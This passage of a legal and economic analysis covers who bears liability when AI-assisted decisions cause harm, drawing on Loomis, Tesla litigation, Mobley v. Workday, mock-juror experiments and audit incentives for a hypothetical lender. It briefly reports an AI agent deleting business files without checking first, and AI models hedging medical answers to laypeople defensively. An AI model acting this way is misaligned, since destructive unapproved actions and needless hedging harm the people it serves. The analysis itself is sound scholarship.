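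One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. The operators thought the valve was closed because a light on the control panel had gone out, but that meant only that the system had told the valve to close. Believing that the reactor had too much water, they cut back the emergency cooling. Many accounts of the accident stressed their mistakes. Like the lender's summaries, the light was accurate but incomplete, and the operators could not see what it left out.

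The lender's officers are in a similar position. A manager might blame an officer, but this does not help the lender against a refused applicant, because respondeat superior makes the lender liable for the officer's carelessness. The officer may lose a job or a promotion, but the lender pays the damages. The developer has more to gain from blaming the officer, since it doesn't employ that person and can argue that a competent reader would have caught the omission.

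### A judge who remains the judge

Courts themselves have relied on the person using software to make its use acceptable. In 2013 Wisconsin prosecutors charged Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The sentencing judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates a person's risk of reoffending. The judge mentioned Loomis's high scores, ruled out probation and sentenced him to six years in prison.

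Loomis appealed, partly because the developer, Northpointe, kept its method secret, so he could not properly challenge the scores. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It said judges could consult COMPAS but could not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Judges also had to give independent reasons for the sentence. The court required reports to carry warnings, for example that the method is secret, that the scores rest on data about groups, and that some studies had questioned whether the program overrated the risk of minority offenders.

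The sentencing judge had said the sentence would have been the same without the scores, and the Supreme Court gave weight to that statement. But people are bad at identifying what influenced them, and the experiments with biased writing assistants suggest that warnings do not fix this. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, noted that the court had asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and had received few answers. Her colleagues had also refused to let Northpointe file a brief.

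The judges therefore made a person responsible for handling a tool that nobody in the courtroom could explain, and required nothing of the company that could explain it. Sentencing judges at least have legal training and a full case file, and their decisions can be appealed. The lender's officers could meet the same condition after seeing only a summary.

### Moving liability outside the loop

A "human in the loop" is a person who takes part in an individual automated decision. Companies put people in this role for several reasons, according to *Humans Outside the Loop* (Tschider, 2024). Some products can't work without a human, and others need a supervisor to catch malfunctions. But a company may also want somebody to absorb the liability. Tschider would move that liability back to the people who chose the data, designed the product and tested it.

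Tesla is the main example. Its manual told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to act immediately, even when using a feature called Full Self-Driving. Tesla then argued that inattentive drivers had caused the crashes, and Tschider reports that this argument defeated most of the lawsuits. Juries have since become less predictable. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami put a third of the fault for a fatal crash on Tesla and two-thirds on the driver, who had been reaching for a dropped phone. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages.

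Tschider thinks courts should refuse to let developers shift liability to individuals in this way. A person who cannot see how the system works, and who tends to trust it, cannot do the task that would justify the blame. Developers often add a human late, as a fail-safe, without designing the product around what people can do. A developer that can blame its users also has less reason to test the product. Tschider would combine legal duties on design, testing and governance with a consistent form of product liability. Courts would order each company to disclose evidence in proportion to its part in the design and its control over the system.

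This argument is mostly about developers, but the lender also has people outside the loop. The officers' managers chose the product, set the workload and decided that officers would stop reading full files. When an AI system's influence is quiet, moving responsibility outward from the officers therefore often means assigning it to the deployer's managers before the developer.

The proposal is weaker where the person in the loop could have prevented the harm. An officer who has the retired teacher's full file, enough time to read it and the authority to approve her loan is well placed to notice her pension. If the officer ignored the file, it would be odd to excuse the lender merely because software was involved. Whether the person had the information, time and authority to prevent the harm is a more useful test than whether they were in the loop.

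### What mock jurors do with the AI's share

In most American injury trials, a jury decides how much each party was at fault. Jurors may want to blame the AI itself, which cannot be a defendant or pay anybody. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested where that blame goes. They recruited 199 Americans online and gave each of them two of four invented cases:

- Scammers faked a kidnapping with a voice cloned from online videos.
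- Somebody gave a friend with kidney problems a weight-loss plan from an AI system.
- An unpublished manuscript leaked after an editor gave it to an AI system.
- An AI agent deleted business files from a shared server, whose manager had ignored advice to make backups.

The participants first learned a simplified definition of legal fault, which required a lack of care, a but-for link to the harm and foreseeability. They then went through three phases:

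1. They divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the company that supplied the AI and the AI itself.
2. They learned that the AI was not a legal person and divided the fault among the other three.
3. They learned how the law turns fault into money and divided the fault again, while a calculator showed what each party would owe.

Nguyen and colleagues call the supplying company the deployer. It is the developer in the terms used here, and an organisation like the lender would be the user.

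In the first phase, 69 of the 190 participants who passed a reading check on both cases (36%) gave the AI some of the blame in at least one case. They did so most often for the leaked manuscript (40%) and least often for the weight-loss plan (10%). One participant said the AI in the file-deletion case deserved most of the blame because it had not checked with anyone first. People who thought of their everyday AI tools as having minds were hardly more likely to blame the AI.

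How often this blame then moved to the victim or user depends on how it is measured. Three participants gave the same first answers about the manuscript but reacted differently when they could no longer blame the AI.

| Answer | Victim | Developer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, first phase | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Participant A, second phase | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Participant B, second phase | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
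| Participant C, second phase | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The broader measure counts a leak whenever the developer doesn't take on the AI's whole share of the blame, apart from small differences. B and C both leaked blame by this measure. The narrower measure first removes the AI and scales up the other shares. The developer had 40 of the remaining 85 points, or 47%, so B only kept everyone's relative blame the same and did not leak. C leaked by this measure too, because the developer's share fell when it should have risen.

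By the broader measure, blame leaked in 73% of the answers that had blamed the AI (71 of 97). It went to the user alone in 31 answers, to the victim alone in 23 and to both in 17. By the narrower measure, it leaked in 27% (26 of 95).

The choice between these figures is partly a legal argument. Anyone who uses the 73% figure assumes that a developer should answer for everything its AI does, as an employer does for its staff, but that is the point in dispute. Using the 27% figure means treating the AI like a bankrupt defendant, whose share American courts usually divide among the other parties in proportion to their own shares. The 27% figure is better evidence that people judge the remaining parties differently once they can't blame the machine.

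Even 27% may be too high. The researchers did not ask a comparison group to repeat the task with the AI still included, so some of the change may come from participants reconsidering their answers. The participants all had university degrees and judged alone from a one-paragraph story, whereas real jurors hear evidence and argue with each other. Earlier experiments also conflict. Nguyen and colleagues cite one in which people blamed an automated driver less than a human driver when both made mistakes, and another in which they blamed automated drivers more.

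### Who pays when one party cannot

Nguyen and colleagues propose applying joint and several liability whenever two or more parties carelessly supplied or used generative AI and together caused a single harm. Under this rule, a victim can recover the full damages from any one of the defendants. Many states have limited the rule, so a defendant often owes only its own share.

Suppose the manuscript's author lost $100,000 and the jury agreed with participant C. The author bears 25% of the blame, so the most they can collect is $75,000. If each defendant owes only its share, the developer owes $30,000 and the editor owes $45,000, so an author whose editor has no money collects $30,000. Under joint and several liability, the author could collect the full $75,000 from the developer. But if the jury had agreed with participant A, the author could have collected $90,000. Joint and several liability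 cannot recover the $15,000 difference, which the author lost because the jury shifted more of the blame to them.

The third phase tested whether jurors would invent a little fault for a wealthy developer so that it had to pay everyone's share. It used four rules under which a small change in fault can greatly change how much a party owes. Among participants who learned one of these rules, 10 of 258 answers crossed the relevant threshold, compared with 3 of 131 in the comparison group. One person raised the developer's fault from 10% to 51%, exactly the point at which it could owe everything. Those who explained such changes cited the facts of the case and did not mention the money.

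Manipulation was rare, but participants had little temptation because the researchers did not tell them whether any party was unable to pay. Courts usually withhold this from juries too, though a real juror can guess that a software company has more money than a freelance editor. The estimated effect of joint and several liability alone was close to zero, but the data are also consistent with an increase of about seven percentage points.

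The proposal matters most when the organisation using the AI is small or insolvent, but the lender can pay its own damages, and the applicants it refused did nothing to cause that. The applicants' bigger problem is that a jury would see an officer's signature, whereas the participants in the experiment knew from the start that AI was involved.

### Doctors who overrule the AI

Medicine provides a better test of how jurors judge a professional who has received AI advice. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (*NEJM AI*, 2025), Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues told 1,334 American adults about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer. Some participants heard nothing about AI. Others heard either that an AI system had also missed the problem or that the system had found it and the radiologist had disagreed. The table shows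 how many thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care.

| What participants learned | Missed brain bleed | Missed cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of AI | 56% | 65% |
| The AI also missed it | 50% | 64% |
| The AI also missed it, and its all-clears are wrong 1% of the time | 34% | 56% |
| The AI found it | 73% | 79% |
| The AI found it, but half its alarms are false | 49% | 73% |

Overruling a correct AI made the radiologist look much worse. Agreeing with a mistaken AI did not clearly protect the radiologist compared with using no AI. Information about the AI's error rate helped the radiologist a lot in the brain-bleed case, but the differences in the cancer case were small enough to be due to chance.

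In an earlier experiment, reported in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer found a similar asymmetry. They gave each of 2,000 American adults one of four stories in which an AI system recommended standard or unusual treatment, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient came to harm. Participants judged doctors who accepted advice to give standard care less liable than those who rejected it. Doctors who rejected advice to give unusual care, and gave standard care instead, gained no comparable protection. The researchers concluded that liability was unlikely to discourage doctors from using AI and might encourage it.

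Both experiments asked individuals about short scenarios, so the percentages do not predict real verdicts. The results are still troubling for anyone who relies on a human check, because jurors who are harsh on reviewers for overruling the machine give them a reason to stop questioning it. A radiologist who follows every alarm avoids the most damaging position in court. If half the alarms are false, many healthy patients will undergo unnecessary tests, but they are less likely to sue than somebody with an untreated brain bleed.

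The lender's officers have no recommendation to overrule, but their lawyer could still tell jurors about the summaries' error rate. Jurors who learn how often the summaries omit income may forgive an officer who missed an omission and blame the managers who knew the rate and did not act on it.

### Bringing the developer into court

Mock jurors can assign fault to a developer because it is already a defendant in their case, whereas the main dispute in *Mobley v. Workday* has been whether a developer can be a defendant at all.

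Derek Mobley is a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through hiring software made by Workday and that every employer rejected him. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection within an hour. In 2023 he sued Workday, but none of the employers, for discrimination based on race, age and disability.

Federal employment law mainly binds employers, and Workday's software was screening applicants for other companies. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Judge Rita Lin rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency. But the statutes count an employer's agents as employers, and she accepted that Workday could be an agent because employers had allegedly delegated to it the traditional task of rejecting applicants. Workday would not have been liable as an agent if its software had merely applied a rule the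 employer chose, as a spreadsheet can sort people by date of birth.

Judge Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination and let the disparate-impact claims continue. At that stage, a judge assumes the alleged facts are true, so she did not decide whether the software discriminates.

In May 2025 the case grew much larger. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) allows other applicants to join the age claim if they meet all of these conditions:

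- They were 40 or older and had applied through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020.
- Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened their application.
- The result was not a recommendation to hire them.
- The employer received that result, or the software rejected them automatically.

Workday told the court that 1.1 billion applications had been rejected through its software in the period. This is a count of applications, and one person may have sent hundreds, though many reports use it to describe the size of the collective. It also includes applications from people under 40 and applications the AI never assessed. Nobody yet knows how many people qualify for the collective. One Workday tool rates an applicant's match with a job as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low", and Lin left the parties to work out which ratings count as a recommendation.

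The certification is preliminary. For now, eligible people receive a notice and can choose to join the collective. Workday can ask Lin to break it up after both sides have exchanged evidence. The collective does not cover the race and disability claims.

The definition covers an unusually wide range of quiet influence. An applicant can qualify even if a recruiter saw a "low" rating and made the decision personally, regardless, at this stage, of how much the recruiter relied on the rating. Lin treated the injury as having to compete on unequal terms, so applicants who want a court order to stop the practice need not prove that they would have got the job. Those who want damages may have to prove more. A plain summary would probably fall outside the definition because it does not score, sort, rank or screen anybody.

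In July 2025 Lin added features that make recommendations for recruiters to review, from HiredScore, a company Workday had bought. Chang notes that Workday can exclude a customer by showing that the customer received no scores or rankings, or never used the AI features to score or screen candidates.

According to HR Dive, Workday argued in January 2026 that job applicants cannot bring disparate-impact claims under federal age-discrimination law, as two appeals courts elsewhere have held. A 2017 decision in Lin's district had held that they can, but Workday said that decision relied on an agency's interpretation to which judges no longer have to defer. Lin replied that the decision had not depended on such deference. In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, the employment lawyer Heather Bussing read the order of 6 March as changing very little. Later that month Workday asked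 for permission to appeal before trial.

In the latest ruling, on 22 June, Lin let most of the newer claims continue. According to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), people outside California can sue under that state's discrimination law because Workday allegedly acted from its headquarters there. Lin also kept a claim that the software screens out disabled people through indirect signs such as employment gaps. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the right procedure to add it. Workday denies the allegations and says its tools look only at qualifications and make no hiring decisions.

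California's employment regulations have included a similar idea since October 2025. They define an agent to include anyone who performs a traditional employer function on the employer's behalf, even partly through an automated system. Chang thinks this confirms Lin's approach.

The agent theory has limits. If a company downloads an open model and runs it without help, Chang sees no agency relationship with the model's publisher, so the company alone is responsible. In January 2026, applicants who sued Eightfold, whose software recommends candidates to recruiters, relied on consumer reporting laws instead of the agent theory. Chang thinks they did so partly because Eightfold has less influence over the final decision than Workday. Lin's reasoning also rests on the word "agent" in employment statutes, so the lender's applicants could not simply reuse it in a credit case.

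### Contracts that move the loss

A developer that loses in court may not bear the cost. Its contract may require the customer to indemnify it, or may cap what the customer can claim from it. Suppose the lender pays $120,000 a year for its summaries and the contract caps the developer's liability at one year's fees. If the lender owes applicants $3 million, it can recover at most 4% of that from the developer, even if the developer caused the whole problem.

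These terms bind only the companies that signed them. A refused applicant can still sue the developer if the law provides a claim, but the two companies will already have agreed which of them ultimately pays. Workday has more than 10,000 business customers, and Chang says it already negotiates indemnities with them. Chang argues that this answers the complaint that agent liability would ruin software companies, because the law decides who is responsible to the applicant and the companies can then agree how to divide the cost.

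That works if both companies understand the risk. A lender that knows the summaries omit some income can demand a lower price or a better product. It cannot bargain over a defect that only the developer knows about, and a small lender may have to accept the standard terms even when it knows the risk. Colorado's new law will void some indemnities in discrimination cases, but most contracts of this kind remain enforceable. Tschider notes that American courts rarely strike down limits on liability unless the limits are badly drafted or too broad.

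Tschider gives a sample clause in which a manufacturer must cover any claim that results from its own failure to follow the robot supplier's manual. If the manual requires a person to supervise the robot and intervene, almost any accident will look like a failure to follow it. Tschider argues that courts should refuse to enforce such a transfer of liability against an individual, but is more willing to accept one between sophisticated organisations.

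The distinction is less helpful for the lender, which is a sophisticated organisation that depends on its officers to carry out the contract. Suppose the developer's manual requires officers to compare every summary with the full file. At $50 a file, checking 50,000 applications would cost $2.5 million a year. If the summaries save the lender $2 million, no lender that meant to follow the instruction would buy the product. The developer is selling a way to avoid reading files while making the customer promise to read them, so a court should be slow to let the developer rely on that promise.

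An instruction to check the file before refusing anybody would instead cost the lender about $300,000 a year for 6,000 refusals. The lender would keep most of its savings, and the officers would find the missing income. A lender that accepted this duty and then ignored it would have little ground to object to paying for the resulting harm.

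## Which rules give deployers a reason to oversee their AI

Contracts and juries determine who pays for a harm after it happens. The refused applicants would have been better off if the lender had caught the problem beforehand, and the lender is well placed to do so because it holds both the full files and the summaries. Economists who study liability usually assume that a company takes a precaution when the precaution costs less than the liability it avoids. On that assumption, whether the lender oversees its AI depends on how much of the harm it expects to pay for and whether looking for problems changes that amount.

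### What an audit is worth to the lender

Suppose the lender can run a yearly audit programme for $400,000. This costs more than the single comparison the director declined, because the lender repeats the comparison whenever the developer updates the model and corrects any problems it finds. The programme prevents 80% of the $3 million harm, or $2.4 million, so each dollar the lender spends prevents $6 of harm to applicants.

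The lender saves much less. Most refused applicants never learn about the summaries, so suppose victims recover only 5% of their losses. The lender then pays $150,000 a year in damages without the audit and $30,000 with it, so it would spend $400,000 to save $120,000. The audit pays for itself only if victims recover at least about 17% of their losses.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives a general version of this argument, in which the effort deployers put into checking approaches zero as the share of the harm they bear does. Checking also produces precedents, tools and knowledge that other companies can use, so each deployer does all the work of its own checking but gets only a small part of the benefit.

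The lender would take a cheaper precaution at a lower recovery rate. Having officers open the full file before refusing anyone would cost $50 per refusal. One refusal in six is wrongful, so each check prevents an average of $500 of harm, but if victims recover only 5% of their losses, it saves the lender just $25. The lender would start checking once victims recovered more than 10%.

These calculations treat the recovery rate as fixed, but an audit also leaves records. A spreadsheet listing the refused applicants whose summaries omitted income is the evidence a claimant's lawyer needs. Suppose such records raise recovery to 40% of the $600,000 of harm that remains. The lender now pays $240,000 in damages, $90,000 more than the $150,000 it would have paid without the audit, even though it has prevented four-fifths of the harm.

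Larger damages make this worse. If a legislature tripled them, the lender would pay $450,000 without an audit and $720,000 with one.

The incentive reverses if victims' recovery depends on whether the lender audited. Suppose victims recover 40% from deployers that did not audit, perhaps because courts presume those deployers caused the harm, and 5% from deployers that did. The lender then pays $430,000 if it audits, including the cost of the audit, and $1.2 million if it doesn't.

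### Penalised for looking

Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, analysed how liability affects a firm's incentive to monitor its employees for intentional wrongs, such as securities fraud. Suppose a brokerage firm is strictly liable for its brokers' fraud and is considering whether to record their phone calls. Recording discourages some fraud because brokers fear being caught, which reduces the firm's liability (the deterrent effect). It also makes the authorities more likely to discover the fraud that still occurs, which increases the firm's liability (the liability enhancement effect).

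In their example, five employees commit a wrong if the firm does not monitor them, and the authorities detect each wrong with a probability of 1/5. If the firm monitors, only three do, but the probability rises to 1/2. With a fine of *F* for each detected wrong, the firm expects to pay

- without monitoring: 5 × 1/5 × *F* = *F*
- with monitoring: 3 × 1/2 × *F* = 1.5*F*, plus the cost of monitoring.

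No fine is large enough to make this firm monitor, because a larger *F* increases the second amount by more than the first.

A duty-based rule gives a firm a reason to oversee its AI by making the firm liable only if it failed to monitor properly. If a firm that fails to monitor can expect to pay a fine of twice what monitoring costs, it can save half that amount by monitoring properly, because it would then owe no fine.

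Strict liability still has advantages. Arlen and Kraakman think it is usually better at encouraging preventive measures, which make wrongs harder to commit without making them easier to detect. The firm knows which measures will work, and the court only has to measure the harm. As Shavell argued, strict liability also limits how much of a harmful activity a firm does. Duty-based rules are better at encouraging firms to monitor, investigate and report, provided courts can tell whether a firm has done so properly. For the lender, opening an applicant's file before refusing them is mainly preventive, while counting how often the summaries omit income is monitoring. Strict liability might therefore persuade the lender to open files but leave it reluctant to count omissions.

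They recommend combining the two approaches. Penalties would be high, but lower for firms that monitor and report. Even a firm that did everything required would owe the harm divided by the probability of detection. At 40% recovery, the audited lender would pay 2.5 times each proven loss, so it would expect to pay for all $600,000 of the remaining harm. This improves on the rule in which audited deployers face 5% recovery, because a lender that expects to pay only $30,000 for that harm has little reason to reduce it further.

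Legislators have also tried keeping audits out of court. By the end of 1996, at least 18 American states had some form of privilege for companies' environmental audits. A similar privilege for AI audits would hold the lender's recovery rate at 5%, so auditing would no longer increase the damages it pays. But the audit would still cost $400,000 and save only $120,000, and applicants would lose their best evidence.

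Fear of creating evidence affects how companies behave. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports that companies suppress forensic findings after incidents because the findings could prove negligence, and it cites evidence of this in cyber insurance. AI could worsen the problem by producing more such evidence. Mukherjee and Chang point out that an AI system's internal risk assessments can supply the probabilities and losses that Hand's formula for negligence requires. This helps claimants, but it gives a deployer a reason to switch the assessments off unless a court would hold their absence against the deployer, as Yao proposes for missing logs.

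The theory needs some adjustment for software. Brokers commit less fraud when they know somebody is listening, but monitoring does not deter a summariser. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, argues that liability affects an AI system's behaviour only through the organisation around it, which has to turn the threat of liability into controls before the system acts. An audit of the summaries therefore prevents harm only once somebody corrects the product or changes the procedure. This makes oversight easier in one respect, because the lender's audit does not depend on anyone believing in it, whereas a brokerage has to convince its staff that it listens to the recordings.

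### Rewarding audits that find nothing

If an audit lowers a company's liability, the company may buy the cheapest one that qualifies. Suppose a consultant offers the lender a $50,000 audit that checks the summaries for false statements but ignores omissions. The audit prevents no harm, but if courts accept it, the lender pays 5% of $3 million in damages. The lender's total cost is then $200,000, less than half the $430,000 cost of the genuine programme.

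The genuine programme has the lower expected cost only if courts treat the cheap one as no audit at all in more than about 22% of cases. Above that rate, the cheap programme's expected cost exceeds $430,000.

*Profitable Misconduct* (Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer, 2025) shows that reducing penalties for companies that self-report or have a compliance programme can increase social harm by making misconduct more profitable. In ProMarket, Arlen and Lewis Kornhauser argue that adopting an "ostensibly effective" programme should not exempt a company from liability. Their argument is consistent with the 1997 proposal, which never let firms escape all liability, but it casts doubt on rules that treat a completed audit as a full defence.

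### Should the deployer or the developer pay?

In *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026) model how liability affects both deployers and developers. The deployer is an expert, such as a doctor, who uses an AI system's advice and can pay to check whether it is reliable. If the expert is liable for harm, she has the right incentive to check. If the developer is liable, it has a reason to make the system more accurate, but the expert has less reason to check it. The paper concludes that making the expert liable is worthwhile only if it leads her to check, and that liability should move to the developer once the system is accurate enough to make checking unnecessary.

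For the lender, a check costs $50 and a wrongful refusal costs the applicant $3,000, so checking a refusal is worthwhile if the chance that it is wrongful is above one in 60. At present the chance is one in six. If a better product reduced it to one in 100, even a lender that paid for all the harm could reasonably stop checking, and further improvement would have to come from the developer. But if applicants recover only 5% of their losses from the lender, it won't check unless at least one refusal in three is wrongful. De Chiara and colleagues also find that better technology can backfire by ending supervision while it is still desirable.

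The expert in the model cares about her reputation, so she may check even when someone else pays. Reputation is a weaker motive for the lender's officers, because they rarely find out that they refused a good applicant.

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one developer that supplies several competing firms. Competition generally makes the firms invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits, while the developer may invest too little because it does not receive the full benefit. But Tsoy assumes that accidents cost the firms money through lost reputation or penalties, as when a travel agency's chatbot gives customers bad legal advice. A customer may notice the bad advice, whereas a refused loan applicant does not know that the lender's summary was incomplete. Competition therefore gives the lender a reason to adopt fast summaries but little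 reason to find out what they omit.

Duties imposed only on deployers could also be counterproductive. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) finds that weak rules for the companies that adapt AI to particular uses can reduce overall safety, while suitable standards for both those companies and the developer can benefit everyone. Tsoy does not find this effect and attributes it to earlier work's simpler assumptions about costs and competition. In Tsoy's model, minimum safety standards increase investment, although strict ones reduce profits and may slow adoption.

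Chan (2026), in *Optimal Medical Liability for AI*, argues that the best available rule may be strict liability, negligence or no liability, depending on what medical records show. If the records can separate an AI system's error from a patient's failure to follow advice and from the natural course of the disease, a court can give the developer the right incentive by making it pay for the error. If they cannot, the ideal result may be unattainable under any rule. Chan adds that developers can design the records on which their own liability will depend. A lender has similar control when it chooses whether to store its summaries, which is a good reason to require records before choosing a standard of fault.

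### Ranking the rules

To compare the rules, assume that the lender is solvent, uninsured and interested only in its costs, and that courts can recognise a genuine audit. Assume also that victims recover 5% of their losses if nobody tells them about the AI and 40% if the lender has to tell them. Under strict liability, audit records also raise recovery to 40%. Under negligence, an audit is a complete defence. A duty to test and keep records makes a lender without an audit pay for 40% of the harm and a lender with one pay for 5%.

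| Rule | Cost without an audit | Cost with an audit | Gain from auditing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondeat superior, if no employee was careless | $0 | $400,000 | –$400,000 |
| Strict liability, applicants not told | $150,000 | $640,000 | –$490,000 |
| Negligence, applicants not told | $150,000 | $400,000 | –$250,000 |
| Strict liability, applicants told | $1.2 million | $640,000 | $560,000 |
| Negligence, applicants told | $1.2 million | $400,000 | $800,000 |
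| Duty to test and keep records | $1.2 million | $430,000 | $770,000 |

Telling applicants about the AI matters more than the choice between negligence and strict liability. Either rule gives the lender a reason to audit, but only if applicants have that information.

The duty to test and keep records ranks first because a regulator can enforce it even if no applicant suspects anything. Negligence ranks second. It does slightly better in the table when applicants know about the AI, but only with a separate notice rule and a court willing to recognise a duty of care for financial loss. Strict liability ranks third because it encourages prevention but penalises record-keeping.

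Respondeat superior is fourth. It gives the lender no reason to audit its AI if the officers behaved reasonably, and even gives it an incentive to replace a careless clerk with software. It looks better than strict liability in the table when nobody tells applicants about the AI, but only because it takes no account of the harm. If an employee was careless, the rule works much like strict liability, because the employer's own precautions are no defence.

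The doctrines about knowledge come last because they apply only to claims that require proof of knowledge, and they mostly affect what a company does after somebody notices a problem. Willful blindness gives a director who has received a clear warning a strong reason to order a test, especially if ignoring the warning could lead to a fraud claim with triple damages. Before any warning, it gives the director no reason to look and some reason to discourage warnings. Collective knowledge gives even less reason for oversight. It stops a company from protecting itself by keeping employees' information separate, but each audit finding adds to what the company knows, and the doctrine doesn't count the audit in the company's favor.

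This order depends on courts and regulators being able to define a good audit. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, doubts that anyone can yet do this for AI. In an interview for Douglas, *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, Lior favours strict liability now and expects a shift to negligence once people understand which precautions work. The argument is good when applied to AI agents that do unexpected things, but less persuasive for summaries, because comparing them with the original files is an obvious precaution.

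### New York's audit law

New York City was the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring algorithms. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers that use these tools to commission an independent audit every year, publish the results and notify candidates.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 (5%) and notices from 13 (3%). Employers have considerable discretion to decide whether the law covers their tools, so an outsider cannot tell whether an employer that posted nothing had no covered tool, decided that its tool was exempt, or ignored the law.

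The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city regulator's enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and found it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The regulator examined 32 companies and identified one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same group (AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 Statistics*). According to the Comptroller's notice, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the regulator struggled most when employers disclosed nothing.

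If all 17 were real violations, the regulator caught about 6% of them, close to the 5% recovery rate assumed for the lender. At that rate, an employer risks little by staying silent, whereas complying means publishing figures that rejected candidates can use against it. The audits compare a tool's selection rates for different groups, so they can reveal a ratio below the four-fifths threshold. Arlen and Kraakman's theory predicts silence under these conditions, although the studies cannot show why any particular employer posted nothing.

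Compliance may improve, because the regulator has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations (DCI Consulting, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees.

Better compliance would not guarantee useful audits. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that New York's rules leave auditors to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The rules also allow an audit to exclude some historical data if the employer discloses the exclusion. The required comparisons cover sex, race and ethnicity, so such an audit would not test for the lender's pension problem, which affects older people.

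A poor standard can do more harm than none. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of audits of DNA-analysis software, describes how an audit can arguably comply with a standard and still fail to achieve what the standard's creators intended. This results in "audit washing", where the audit makes an inadequate system look trustworthy. A useful duty for the lender would therefore have to specify the comparison between summaries and full files, rather than just require "an audit".

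### Does human review catch the errors?

Deployers often answer questions about oversight by saying that a person checks the output. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 86 AI systems in use, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation. It also cites a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They felt confident but missed defects that caused no visible failure, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would reveal a particular fault.

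Reviewers' beliefs about the error rate can determine whether they check sources at all. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested reviews of AI-drafted briefs, 30% of which contained a planted error. The reviewer looked up no sources in 29 of 40 reviews when told that the rate was 3%, but looked up at least one in all 40 when aware of the true rate. Whenever the reviewer looked up a line that exposed a wrong figure, the reviewer corrected it, and all 16 missed errors were in reviews where that line had not been looked up. The experiment did not examine how human attention declines when errors are rare. Still, it suggests that review and auditing depend on each other, since a lender has to measure the error rate before it can tell its officers what to expect.

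Measurement can also show when review is unnecessary. *Counting the Bandages* gives a rule for when a deployer can skip review: if the acceptable error rate is *q*, it must first check about 3/*q* randomly chosen cases and find no errors. Checking the lender's refusals stops being worthwhile when fewer than one in 60 is wrongful, so the lender would need to check about 180 refusals and find none wrongful, at a cost of only $9,000. It would have to repeat the test after each significant change to the model.

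Other evidence shows that AI can make reviewers better. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether debt-collection cases met the requirements for a judgment against a debtor who had not responded. Reviewers using an AI assistant that cited the documents made 62% fewer errors about the balance owed and 48% fewer about the debtor's address, and worked 24% to 34% faster. The assistant directed them to the original evidence, whereas the lender's summaries replaced it. A product that highlighted each source of income in the full file might give the lender most of the speed it wanted and help its officers find the retired teacher's pension.

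Courts and regulators need a way to tell real review from a mere signature. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) sets out conditions they could test. Reviewers need enough time, the relevant evidence and the ability to do the task unaided, and they should record their own judgment before seeing the AI's. The deployer should also plant known errors and measure how many reviewers catch. A reviewer who never overrides a system with a known error rate is not really reviewing it. If one in six of the lender's 6,000 annual refusals is wrongful, effective reviewers should reverse about 1,000 a year. If they reversed only ten, the review would not be working as a safeguard.

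A good score on planted errors is not conclusive, because they may be easier to catch than natural ones, but a bad score is strong evidence of poor oversight. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that automation bias depends partly on the developer's design and partly on factors the deployer controls, such as how it organises the work.

### When liability makes companies too careful

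Liability can also lead companies to protect themselves in ways that harm their customers. *Defensive AI* (Gringras, 2026) finds that most leading AI models give a doctor the full clinical picture but hedge when a layperson asks about the same symptoms. Hedging can reduce developers' liability for bad advice, but it may leave a patient unaware of a life-threatening condition.

A developer liable for everything its summaries omitted would have a reason to omit less and less, until officers had to read something almost as long as the original file. It could also attach a warning to every page. If the lender had to pay for wrongful refusals but not for the harm that unaffordable loans did to borrowers, it might approve doubtful applicants.

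Making the developer liable can reduce the use of good AI. De Chiara and colleagues find cases in which experts avoid a system even though the developer would pay for the harm. The experts know they would have little incentive to check its output, and a bad outcome would still damage their reputations.

These objections are serious when applied to making companies pay more than the harm they cause, or pay for only one kind of mistake. They are weaker when applied to requiring a deployer to test its product, because the lender can do that without changing whom it approves until it finds a fault.

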